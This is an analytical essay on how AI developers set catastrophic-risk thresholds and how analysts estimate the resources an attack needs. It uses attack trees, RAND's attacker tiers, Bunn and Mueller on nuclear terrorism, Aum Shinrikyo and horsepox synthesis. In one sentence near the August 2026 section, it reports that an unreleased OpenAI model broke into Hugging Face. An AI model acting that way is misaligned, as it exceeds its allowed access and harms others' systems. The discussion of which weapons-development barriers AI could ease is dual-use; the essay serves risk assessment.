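The general definitions suggest that High covers known threats and Critical covers novel ones, but the detailed wording allows some known threats to count as Critical too. An AI that made an already regulated biological agent without human help would be Critical, even though the agent is well known. The same is true of zero-day exploits, which are not new either, though their number and the absence of people would be unprecedented. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* uses these terms to describe the first model the company designated Critical, so even that designation did not depend on a new kind of weapon.

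The baselines also vary. OpenAI uses 2021 for biology and 2024 for AI research, and gives no year for cybersecurity. In AI research, High means help equivalent to giving each OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* why OpenAI chose 2024 for this category. He argues that with a 2021 baseline, OpenAI would already have been very close to the threshold when it published the framework.

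AI Lab Watch finds the biology threshold unclear because OpenAI does not specify how many novices the model must enable. The word "meaningful" could cover anything from 0.01% of novices to all of them, so if 10,000 tried, it could mean one success or 10,000. AI Lab Watch also worries that the cybersecurity threshold depends too much on automation, because AI could make human hackers far more productive before it can replace them.

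Tests may also underestimate what attackers can do with the new model. OpenAI tests models with the strongest settings and tools and with almost all refusals removed, and treats the result as a lower bound on what attackers might achieve. AI Lab Watch objects that the purpose of testing is to find an upper bound. In the earlier example, suppose the tests find a 6% chance of success but attackers later reach 9% with better prompts and tools. The uplift over public models is then 1.8-fold instead of 1.2-fold. Goldstein and Sastry had already suggested adding a safety margin for such improvements. OpenAI's governance framework now mentions "appropriate safety margins", and OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it. That answers part of the objection, although OpenAI does not give the size of the margins.

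### When a rival releases first

OpenAI uses a moving baseline as well, when it decides how strong its safeguards must be. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, takes into account the risk that other companies' models already pose. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

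- relaxing the safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk;
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change;
- its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

Suppose a rival's unprotected model has already raised the attacker's chance of success from 2% to 5%, and OpenAI's new model, without safeguards, would raise it to 6%. The new model's capability is still High compared with 2021, but removing all its safeguards would add only one percentage point. OpenAI decides whether that increase is meaningful. It promises to stay more protective than the rival, but its safeguards would only have to be slightly better. If several companies followed the same policy, each could release a slightly more capable model with safeguards just above the weakest on the market, and the risk would rise in the small steps described above.

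Both critics broadly accept the clause. Mowshowitz agrees that precautions can lose some of their value once another company has released something equally dangerous. He also thinks the clause offers an easy excuse, particularly when the rival's model is much weaker. He wants OpenAI to name the rival, and a trusted third party to check that OpenAI's protections include everything the rival does and more. Otherwise, two companies could each call the other the reckless one. AI Lab Watch doesn't trust OpenAI to stay ahead of the rival's safeguards, but it prefers a public admission to silence and thinks the clause could make admitting it easier.

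### Threats that nobody has named

Mowshowitz mainly objects to the criteria OpenAI uses to decide which risks to track. OpenAI tracks a risk only if someone can describe how it would happen and measure it, and he thinks a policy to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail" is doomed against an AI that is smarter than its defenders. OpenAI removed the previous version's category for unknown unknowns. It also removed persuasion, meaning AI's ability to change what people believe and do, saying that the risk does not meet its definition of severe harm and often needs a response from society as a whole. Mowshowitz replies that persuasion could be irreversible, because people an AI had persuaded would not want to reverse it.

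AI Lab Watch is generally as critical of OpenAI as Mowshowitz is, but it considers both removals right. It thinks the category for unknown unknowns never made sense and that OpenAI ignored it anyway. OpenAI has since partly restored persuasion by including "harmful manipulation" in its governance framework, though it calls its approach there exploratory.

Mowshowitz concedes that listing threats can work for models that do only what humans would anticipate. The method suits human attackers with known means, because analysts can describe the steps and look for the bottleneck. It works much less well for novel means, because failing to find any is only weak evidence of safety. Still, a company cannot tell when to stop if a category has no threshold. His more practical proposal is that OpenAI keep tracking the areas it cannot yet measure, judge them by qualitative evidence, and treat a suspected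 High capability as High.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had early evidence that Astra might be Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the existing framework dates from 2023.

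OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls for an approach that goes beyond the company's current framework. It describes changes to monitoring, alignment and containment during training, which mainly protect against the AI itself. It mentions no change to the 2021 baseline or to the clause on rivals.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite by early December. Its 1 September post on Astra still linked to the April 2025 version. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers safeguards from training to release.

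In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Mowshowitz warned at the time that safeguards for Critical models need to be ready before the capability exists. Astra seems to have reached that level before OpenAI updated the framework.

### Meta, Google and Anthropic

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, helped shape OpenAI's five criteria, according to OpenAI. Meta reserved its strictest response for a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario. If "uniquely" means that no other available tool could enable the scenario, the baseline includes every rival's model. This is the most permissive form of the moving baseline, because once two companies have equally dangerous systems, neither system is unique.

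Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the threshold for biological and similar weapons if its help to attackers with low or medium resources would add expected harm on a severe scale. A small uplift for very many people could therefore be enough, so Google has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack.

Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-1 is close to OpenAI's High threshold. A model reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing novel weapons.

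CB-2 therefore compares a model with a human expert on what Anthropic believes is the bottleneck. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology covers a model that enables an expert to develop something new. A model that gave an expert the missing idea but could not do the expert's work might meet OpenAI's threshold but not CB-2. If the bottleneck is instead in testing or production, a model could reach CB-2 without making a novel weapon much more likely.

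In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it acknowledged some uncertainty about CB-2. It also treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1. These judgements affect access. Anthropic offers the same model to everyone as Fable, with strong biological safeguards, and only to vetted organisations and people as Mythos.

These judgements are hard to compare over time because the thresholds also change, so two models can both be "below the threshold" when they were judged against different thresholds. Three versions of Anthropic's safety policy took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes.

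In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in a model's abilities.

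## Estimating the resources an attack requires

Company thresholds depend on judgements about what attackers lack. Anthropic thinks that people trying to develop a novel weapon mainly lack rare expert talent, and OpenAI keeps nuclear weapons off its main list partly because builders would also need fissile material. An analyst can check such a judgement by working out what the whole attack requires:

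1. List the routes to the harm.
2. Split each route into steps that must all succeed.
3. For each step, record the money, people, skill, time, equipment, access and secrecy it needs.
4. For each actor tier, find the cheapest route that an attacker in that tier could complete.
5. Ask which of those requirements AI changes.

Starting at the last stage can mislead, even though companies publish plenty of test results about what their models can do. AI may be very good at a step that attackers can already manage, or at a step on a route that nobody would choose.

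### Attack trees

Analysts often use an attack tree for the first two stages. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, explained the method with the example of a safe. The attacker's goal goes at the top, and the ways of achieving it branch out below:

- Open the safe, by any of:
  - picking the lock
  - cutting the safe open
  - installing it badly in the first place, so that it is easy to open later
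  - learning the combination, by any of:
    - finding it written down
    - getting it from the owner, by any of:
      - threats
      - blackmail
      - a bribe
      - eavesdropping, which requires both:
        - listening to a conversation
        - getting the owner to say the combination during it

In an "or" branch, marked "any of", the attacker needs only one of the options, so the branch requires only the resources for its least demanding option. In an "and" branch, marked "both", the attacker needs every part, so the branch requires the sum of their resources.

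In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If that person gets a pay rise and now wants $80,000, the cheapest attack costs $60,000, presumably for thugs to make threats. The bribe has gone up by $60,000, but the cost of the cheapest attack has gone up by only $40,000 because the attacker can switch methods.

The same thing happens in reverse when AI makes an attack cheaper. If AI had halved the cost of threats to $30,000 before the pay rise, the saving would have made no difference to an attacker who could offer a $20,000 bribe. It would have mattered only if the attacker couldn't use bribery or if the cost of threats had fallen below $20,000.

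Schneier makes a similar point about PGP, a program for encrypting email. People worried about whether its encryption keys were long enough, but an attacker could record the victim's keystrokes much more easily than break the encryption. Longer keys would not prevent keystroke recording.

Which branches matter also depends on the attacker. Organised criminals can afford expensive attacks and will risk prison, some terrorists are willing to die, and bored graduate students probably won't bribe anyone. The owner of a safe holding $100,000 can ignore attacks that cost more than that, but only if the attacker wants a profit.

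Schneier recommends giving the attack tree to someone else to extend, perhaps several times over a few months, and admits that everyone may still miss an attack. Omitting a route makes the harm look harder to cause than it is, while omitting a step within a route makes it look easier. Novel threats are mostly routes that the tree omits. If the steps in its routes are complete, an attack tree can therefore put an upper limit on the resources needed to cause the harm, but it cannot rule out an attack that needs fewer.

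### What each step needs

Money is the easiest requirement to combine, because the amounts can be added. The other requirements combine in different ways, and AI is likely to affect some of them much more than others.

| Requirement | How it combines along a route | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Add up the steps | Cheaper labour, but not cheaper materials |
| People | Enough for the busiest stage, since one person can do several steps | Software can replace staff who work at computers |
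| Skill | The hardest step sets the level that someone on the team must reach | Explanations and troubleshooting, with less help on tacit knowledge |
| Time | Add steps that follow one another; for parallel steps, take the longest | Faster planning and programming, but physical processes still take time |
| Equipment | List everything, counting reusable items once | Suggestions for substitutes, but not the equipment itself |
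| Access | The attacker needs every password, permit or key on the route | More convincing deception, but no right to enter a building |
| Secrecy | Multiply the chances of staying unnoticed at each step | Fewer accomplices, though an AI company may keep records |

Converting every requirement into money hides these differences. A student with $1 million still may not be able to buy a restricted material, and a rich group that hires a team of strangers adds people who might report it to the police.

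### RAND's five tiers

RAND's scale of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, combines several of these requirements. RAND first published the definitions in 2024 to help AI companies protect their models from theft, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces them in full.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access | Examples |
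|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional experience in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists |
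| OC4 | A hundred people with varied expertise, including spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover | Many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | A thousand people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | The top priorities of the most capable states |

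The tiers describe operations, so one organisation can work at several. A skilled criminal group works at a lower tier when it sends out untargeted attacks than when it spends months attacking one bank. The leading states can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5.

OC3 also includes insiders, such as disgruntled employees. An insider has much less money and expertise than a criminal syndicate but already has access to the target. RAND put the two in the same tier because defending against either takes similar investment.

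Attackers in higher tiers can do more, but many attacks are feasible for lower tiers too. RAND listed 38 ways to attack an AI company and found only eight that were probably infeasible for the three lower tiers but feasible for OC4 or OC5. In the later study, experts thought that even OC1 attackers could use exposed passwords, badly configured systems or deception, because these attacks depend mostly on the defender's mistakes.

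The budgets can be misleading for states. RAND gives the example of an exploit for a flaw in the Chrome browser that costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has the exploit can use it again for much less. Spread over a hypothetical hundred operations, it would cost $5,000 per operation. RAND also warns that most attacks by advanced groups go undetected for years, so an estimate based on known cases would understate these groups' capabilities.

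### Six attributes instead of one scale

AI makes it harder to rank attackers on a single scale. An amateur with a large team of AI agents might have as much skilled labour as an OC3 group but none of its infrastructure, so they would not fit any tier well.

Zhang's taxonomy avoids this by scoring its six attributes separately. Five have five levels and one has four, which allows 12,500 possible profiles. Zhang works through two examples:

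| Attribute | Lowest to highest level | Radicalised graduate researcher | Small criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Prompts a chatbot; makes breakthroughs in the field | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Prior knowledge of the field | None; intuitive mastery | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster; an institution of at least 100 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
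| Infrastructure | Publicly available tools; large permanent facilities | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Money | Under $1,000; over $10 million | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | Under a day; over six months | One to six months | A day to a week |

The researcher and the criminals might both count as "moderately capable", but they need different help. The researcher already knows microbiology and can use a university laboratory, so Zhang suggests testing whether AI helps such a person plan. The criminals have money and tools but know little about their target, so AI would help them more by finding information quickly.

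The scoring is less precise than it looks. Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience beyond consumer chatbots, which matches level 1 for technical sophistication, but scores the researcher at 2. Zhang describes the criminal group's fluency as "intermediate" but scores it at 3, the level labeled advanced.

Some evidence supports the money levels on Zhang's scale. In a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, which is only the middle level on the scale. The time levels draw partly on American terrorism cases, in which about one plot in five took ten days or less to plan. These figures come from plots that were mostly simple, so they are a poor guide to what a complicated attack would require.

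### Multiplying the steps

After working out what each step requires and what an attacker has, an analyst estimates the attacker's chance of completing each step. As an invented example, suppose an attack has four steps with chances of 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, each assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded.

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.006, or 0.6%

If AI raises the chance at the first step from 0.5 to 0.95, the total rises to 1.14%. If AI instead raises the chance at the third step from 0.1 to 0.4, the total rises to 2.4%. Here too, AI's help matters most at the bottleneck, although the attacker would still usually fail at that step.

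Let p be the chance of success at one step and R the product of the chances at all the other steps. AI increases the chance at that one step from p to q and does not change R.

improvement = (q × R) ÷ (p × R) = q ÷ p

Since q cannot be more than 1, the improvement cannot be more than 1/p.

| Step | Chance of success | Most that improving this step alone can multiply the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2-fold |
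| 2 | 0.4 | 2.5-fold |
| 3 | 0.1 | 10-fold |
| 4 | 0.3 | 3.3-fold |

A perfect adviser on the first step could therefore do no more than double this attacker's chances. But the rule applies to one step on one route. If AI helps with several steps, the improvements multiply, and if it opens a new route, the odds on the old one don't limit the gain. The rule also sets no useful limit when p is close to zero, as it is for a beginner facing a step that takes years of training. This is why new access can matter so much even when the means are well known.

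If defenders halve an attacker's chance of success at any one step, they halve the attack's overall chance of success. They can therefore choose the step that is easiest to block, which may not be the one the attacker finds hardest.

### Trying again

An attacker who fails at the third step may be able to repeat it. With five independent tries, each with a 0.1 chance, the attacker fails at the step only if all five fail:

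1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

Repeated attempts raise the attacker's chance of success almost exactly as much as AI did when it increased the chance from 0.1 to 0.4. A threat model that assumes only one attempt will underestimate the chance of success without AI and attribute to AI an increase that the attacker could have achieved by persisting. AI can also reduce the resources that repeated attempts require. Zhang cites research by the UK AI Security Institute in which AI systems completed more hacking tasks when they had a bigger budget.

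Retrying works well only if the attacker can tell when a try has failed, and if failing is safe and uses few resources. If each failed try has a 10% chance of getting the attacker caught, the chance of eventually completing the step falls from 41% to about 34%. If half of failed tries get the attacker caught, it falls to 18%.

The tries must also be independent. A 10% success rate could mean that every group succeeds one time in ten, or that one group in ten always succeeds and the rest never do. In the second case, five tries are no better than one. A group that fails because it has misunderstood something will probably keep failing until someone corrects the mistake, and AI can do that.

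### Where the estimates fail

Multiplying the chances of each step gives the right answer only if each chance is estimated assuming the earlier steps succeeded. Analysts often multiply separate averages instead, which treats the steps as unrelated. In practice, the same skilled people, money and hiding place help at every step. If the four figures in the example were separate averages across many groups, multiplying them would still give 0.6%, but the actual share of groups completing all four steps could be anywhere from zero to 10%, depending on whether the same groups succeeded each time.

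Attackers also change their plans. *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) reports that after airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists turned to taking hostages and attempting assassinations, which ultimately killed as many civilians. Counting only hijackings would have made the policy look like a great success.

An estimate can also be too high if it leaves out how defenders react. Suppose AI raises the attacker's chance at the third step in the example to 0.4, and defenders respond by halving the chance at the fourth step, from 0.3 to 0.15. The attacker's overall chance of success is then 1.2% instead of 2.4%, so AI has doubled it rather than quadrupled it. Defenders can respond like this only if they notice the change in time.

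The need for secrecy is easy to leave out of an estimate because legitimate projects don't have it. Suppose an attack needs twenty people, each with a 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 36%, which would cut the attacker's overall chance of success from 0.6% to roughly 0.2%. If AI replaced fifteen of these people and did their work no better, the chance of keeping the secret would rise to 77%. The overall chance of success would more than double without any improvement in the four steps. An uplift test that measures only how well people perform a task would miss this increase.

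### The dispute over nuclear terrorism

The best-known argument over multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps concerns whether terrorists could build and explode a nuclear bomb. The political scientist John Mueller calls the chance "vanishingly small", as quoted in a reply from Harvard's Belfer Center. Drawing on work by the security scholar Michael Levi, Mueller counts about twenty barriers between a terrorist group and a nuclear explosion. According to a University of Ottawa paper by Kwok, Mueller accepts that any single barrier can be overcome but argues that overcoming all of them could be nearly impossible.

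If a group has a 50% chance at each of twenty barriers, its chance of clearing them all is about one in a million. Levi has also used more generous figures, with ten barriers and an 80% chance at each. The result depends enormously on both choices:

| Chance at each barrier | Ten barriers | Twenty barriers |
|---|---|---|
| One in three | 1 in 59,000 | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| One in two | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
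| Four in five | 1 in 9 | 1 in 87 |

The number of barriers depends partly on how an analyst divides up the task. "Build the bomb" can be split into two steps or ten without making the bomb any harder to build. If a step with a 50% chance of success is split into two equally difficult ones, each should get about a 71% chance. An analyst who gives every new step 50% instead halves the estimated chance of overall success with each step added.

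Matthew Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, uses fewer steps and allows for different routes and repeated attempts. In Bunn's example, two capable groups each have a 30% chance of making a serious attempt in any year, so there are 0.6 attempts a year on average. Each attempt uses one of four ways to get a weapon or the material for one:

| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of getting the weapon or material |
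|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% |
| Theft with an insider's help | 30% | 30% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% |
| A state supplies it | 20% | 5% |

Averaged over the four routes, a group has a 20% chance per attempt of getting what it needs. If it succeeds, it has a 40% chance of turning what it got into a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering and exploding that bomb.

chance per attempt = 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056

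chance per year = 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 ≈ 0.034

chance in ten years = 1 − (1 − 0.034)^10 ≈ 0.29

Bunn also multiplies probabilities, so the disagreement is about the numbers and what they should depend on. Bunn's 5.6% per attempt is nearly 60,000 times Mueller's one in a million. Repeated attempts explain very little of the gap, since Bunn expects only about six in a decade. A group would also have a 5.6% chance of success if it faced twenty barriers and had about an 87% chance of clearing each. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether a serious group would clear a typical barrier half the time or nearly nine times out of ten.

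Mueller's estimate is probably too low because it ignores differences between groups. Suppose, as an invented example, that one group in ten is competent and has a 90% chance of clearing each barrier, while the other nine each have a 45% chance. The average chance at the first barrier is then about 50%, as Mueller assumed. But a group picked at random has about a 1.2% chance of clearing all twenty, more than ten thousand times Mueller's figure, and almost all of that comes from the competent group. Most of the weaker groups fail at the early barriers, so 50% is far too low for the groups that reach the later ones.

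The historical record supports Mueller more than Bunn. Some research reactors with bomb-usable uranium had little more than a night watchman and a chain-link fence for security, yet Bunn found no confirmed attack by outside terrorists that was clearly meant to steal nuclear material, and called this "something of a puzzle". Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried the black market and failed. Secrecy can make trading there much harder, because buyers and sellers have to find each other while worrying that the other is a swindler, a killer or a government agent.

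Bunn's rate of attempts also assumes that many went undetected. The known cases alone suggest that each group has a 10–20% chance of making an attempt each year, instead of 30%, which would lower the ten-year risk from 29% to between 11% and 21%. Bunn's figures implied about a 50% chance of no terrorist nuclear explosion in the twenty years since his article, and none has happened. Someone who began undecided between Bunn and Mueller should therefore now favour Mueller, by only two to one. Governments have also spent billions of dollars on nuclear security since then, which may have reduced the risk.

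An explicit model at least lets other people check the working. Bunn considers a counterterrorism policy that removes a fifth of the groups and cuts the others' chance of success by 40%, and concludes that it would reduce the ten-year risk from 29% to 9.4%. But the printed calculation starts from 0.034, the yearly risk, instead of 0.056, the chance per attempt. The correct answer is about 15%, almost the same as the 14% Bunn gives for his other example, better security at nuclear sites. The error makes counterterrorism look clearly better.

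Downes and Hobbs think estimates of the probability of nuclear terrorism are misleading. They call it a "virtual risk", meaning one with so little relevant data that nobody can usefully give it a probability. The yearly estimates they cite range from one in three billion, attributed to Mueller, to more than one in two, attributed to the political scientist Graham Allison. Bunn lists Allison among those estimating the risk over a decade, which would make his estimate about 7% a year, but that is still some 200 million times Mueller's.

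Downes and Hobbs also object to Bunn's use of an event tree, which multiplies the chances along a sequence of events. Engineers used event trees to study accidents in nuclear reactors, but terrorists, unlike reactor parts, learn and adapt. Before running the model, Bunn has to enter the chance that a group will choose the black market, although that choice depends on how well the group expects each route to work. Downes and Hobbs argue that a good model would predict such choices instead of requiring them as inputs. They add that real groups differ widely and rarely follow a fixed sequence of steps.

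These objections are good reasons to distrust the 29%, and Mueller's one in a million even more. But a government still has to decide how much to spend on guarding uranium, and Bunn notes that even a 1% risk over ten years would mean an expected loss of $40 billion. Downes and Hobbs themselves see value in models as a way to organise people's thinking and find where they disagree. Here the disagreement is mostly about how often a competent group gets past a typical barrier, which is useful to know because researchers can look for evidence about individual barriers.

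Bunn's and Mueller's figures also have different implications for AI. Bunn gives a group that has the material a 40% chance of building a bomb, so perfect advice on building it could multiply an attempt's chance of success by at most 2.5. On Mueller's figures, perfect help with any one barrier could only double the chance of success. But if AI raised the chance of clearing each of the twenty barriers from 50% to 60%, the chance of clearing them all would rise 38-fold, to about one in 27,000. Modest help with every step of a long attack can therefore matter far more than perfect help with one step, and a test of a single skill would not detect that broader help.

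## What past programmes cost and what stopped them

Real weapons programmes provide some evidence of how hard each barrier is, because people have since worked out what resources several programmes had, how long they took and where they got stuck.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious cult whose members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. They had also spent years trying to make biological weapons, apparently without harming anyone. The main account of the cult's chemical and biological programmes is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The study draws on interviews with former members, including some on death row. Nobody seems to have questioned the key members closely about the biological work before, because the Japanese authorities were more interested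 in the sarin, which had killed people.

Few terrorist groups have had as many resources as Aum Shinrikyo. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, according to *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the CNAS study. The cult controlled about two dozen properties, had offices in three other countries, and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine and then done doctoral work in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor.

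The cult began serious biological work after losing badly in Japan's 1990 election. Members made an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid that they hoped contained botulinum toxin, and sprayed it from trucks near two American naval bases, an airport and the Japanese parliament. Nobody fell ill. That autumn, police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, and the cult, expecting a raid, dismantled its weapons facilities. It resumed the work in 1992 with anthrax, which it sprayed in 1993, again with no known human casualties.

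The cult's chemical programme did better, killing 20 people and making thousands ill in two sarin attacks, in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The Tokyo attack killed 13 of them, well below even the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds for severe harm, which is more than 50 deaths in one incident. Danzig and colleagues judged, however, that the chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack suggested, in main findings reprinted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011).

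### What better information would have changed

The biological programme went wrong in many ways, and better information would have fixed only some of them.

| What went wrong | Would better information have helped? |
|---|---|
| The cult probably never had a dangerous strain of either organism | Only partly. Two members recalled that the anthrax team knew it had a vaccine strain. The cult avoided legitimate suppliers for fear that someone would trace the purchase |
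| It sprayed botulinum liquid that did not work | Probably not. The liquid had no effect on mice, and a member who nearly drowned in a tank of it did not get ill |
| Other bacteria contaminated its tanks | Somewhat, though keeping a culture clean also takes practice |
| The sprayers worked badly | Probably, but someone would still have had to build and test better ones |
| Leaders exaggerated their progress to please the cult's head, Shoko Asahara | No |
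| Fear of the police repeatedly interrupted the work | No |

Secrecy caused several of these failures. The leadership group did most of the important work itself to keep it quiet, so the cult had to choose its specialists mostly from the dozen or so people Asahara trusted, rather than from its 10,000 members. Endo was a virologist, but anthrax and botulinum toxin both come from bacteria. An ordinary company with the same budget would have advertised for a bacteriologist.

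The chemical and biological programmes had the same leader, the same source of money and the same fear of the police, so secrecy and bad management do not explain why the chemical one succeeded and the biological one failed. Danzig's explanation is that biology depends more on practice than chemistry, where someone trained can follow a recipe. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." The cult could also buy the chemical equipment and materials on the open market. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the history of terrorism offers, but different people did the two kinds of work. A cult with a good bacteriologist and no chemist might have had the opposite results.

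Specialists also disagree about how far to generalise from the failure. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* treats it as a sign that mass-casualty bioterrorism is much harder than people often claim, since the cult had money, dedicated staff and strong motivation. Bleek mostly agrees, but thinks the cult's bungling mattered about as much as the difficulty of the task, and that a later group might be less inept.

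Bleek also calls the failure overdetermined, meaning that if one barrier had not stopped the cult, another almost certainly would have. An adviser who solved only one problem would therefore have made very little difference. Trying again did not help much either, because the cult repeated the same mistake each time, going into mass production without evidence that it had a dangerous strain.

Asahara instead decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Danzig and colleagues are less reassured by the cult's biological failures, because it also failed repeatedly with chemical weapons but kept going until it succeeded.

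### A bomb on paper

Aum also bought land in Australia, hoping to find uranium for a nuclear weapon, but it never built one. The US government had already tested how much of the work a small team could do from published sources. In 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment, named after the worry that an unknown "Nth" country would be the next to get the bomb.

The laboratory picked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, and a third joined the following year. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records, they had to avoid classified information but could use the laboratory's computers. They communicated with their supervisors only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. By April 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design that they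 considered credible without a test.

It is less certain than people usually assume that the design would have worked. One of the physicists remembered a senior colleague saying that the explosion would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". The historian Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, found this too vague to mean much. He also pointed to a heavily censored review in which two Livermore scientists said that confidence in the expected size of the explosion was unwarranted. The records published in 2025 weaken his case a little. In them, the laboratory's James Frank describes the experiment to officials as a success, and a State Department notice calls the design workable, but the details are still secret.

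Even a perfect design would have left most of the work undone. Lawrence Livermore Laboratory had the physicists work only on designing the weapon, not on making the material for it. According to an estimate in an appendix, facilities to produce the plutonium would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and would employ several hundred people. A staff that size would do three person-years of work, the amount the design took, in a few days.

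The Manhattan Project's spending was split in similar proportions. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the total at $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, took $74 million, or about 4%. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, built mainly to produce the bomb material, took more than four-fifths. The design was still essential, since a country with plutonium and no design has no bomb. But these figures support OpenAI's decision to keep nuclear weapons off its main list.

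The experiment is weaker evidence about terrorists than people often claim. The physicists aimed for an explosion big enough to matter in a war, and chose the harder of two designs partly because it was more interesting. Wellerstein points out that a terrorist group could settle for much less. But the physicists were also unusually able. Asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

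### The horsepox dispute

In 2016, researchers at the University of Alberta told a World Health Organization committee that they had made horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Horsepox does not threaten people, but smallpox killed about 300 million in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. The virologist David Evans led the work with his colleague Ryan Noyce. The researchers reported that it took six months and cost only $100,000 (Berger, 2024, *Policy Case Study Synthesis of Horsepox Virus*).

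That famous figure was roughly what the team paid a commercial firm for the DNA, according to KPBS (2018). It did not cover the whole project, and Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus* gives the cost as $100,000 "plus labor". A newcomer would also have had to pay for a laboratory and years of training, whereas Evans had published related research as early as 2003.

The World Health Organization concluded that the method had not required exceptional skill, money or time. Evans disagreed, saying that it "takes a tremendous amount of technical skill", according to an article reposted by Botgadget (2022). Yet CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy* reports that when critics accused the team of publishing a blueprint, Evans said that "it doesn't take a rocket scientist to produce a pox virus" and that many other scientists could do it. Both of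 his statements are true if the work is very hard for outsiders but within reach of many specialists.

*PLOS ONE* published the study in January 2018, after a committee unanimously decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. The committee said the paper gave no new information specifically enabling anyone to make smallpox, because it used methods already known from other viruses. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) called this misleading. The horsepox genome is about 28 times as long as the polio genome, which scientists had synthesised earlier, and the team had to solve several new problems to assemble it.

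Much of this dispute is about the choice of baseline. The committee compared the paper with earlier publications. Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, compared it with what other talented scientists could already work out. The biodefence scholar Greg Koblentz focused on smallpox, whose only known samples are in two guarded repositories, and saw a new way to obtain the virus without access to either. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall (2017), in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, asked who could use the method, and expected the work to remain technically challenging even after publication, which would rule out some kinds of attacker.

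Inglesby (2018) argues that a published method lowers the technical hurdles to making smallpox, while Noyce and Evans reply that methods sections leave out details familiar to experts. The experiment cannot settle this, because the people who did it already had the practical skills. It is good evidence that an experienced laboratory could do such work in 2016, but almost no evidence about whether people without those skills could.

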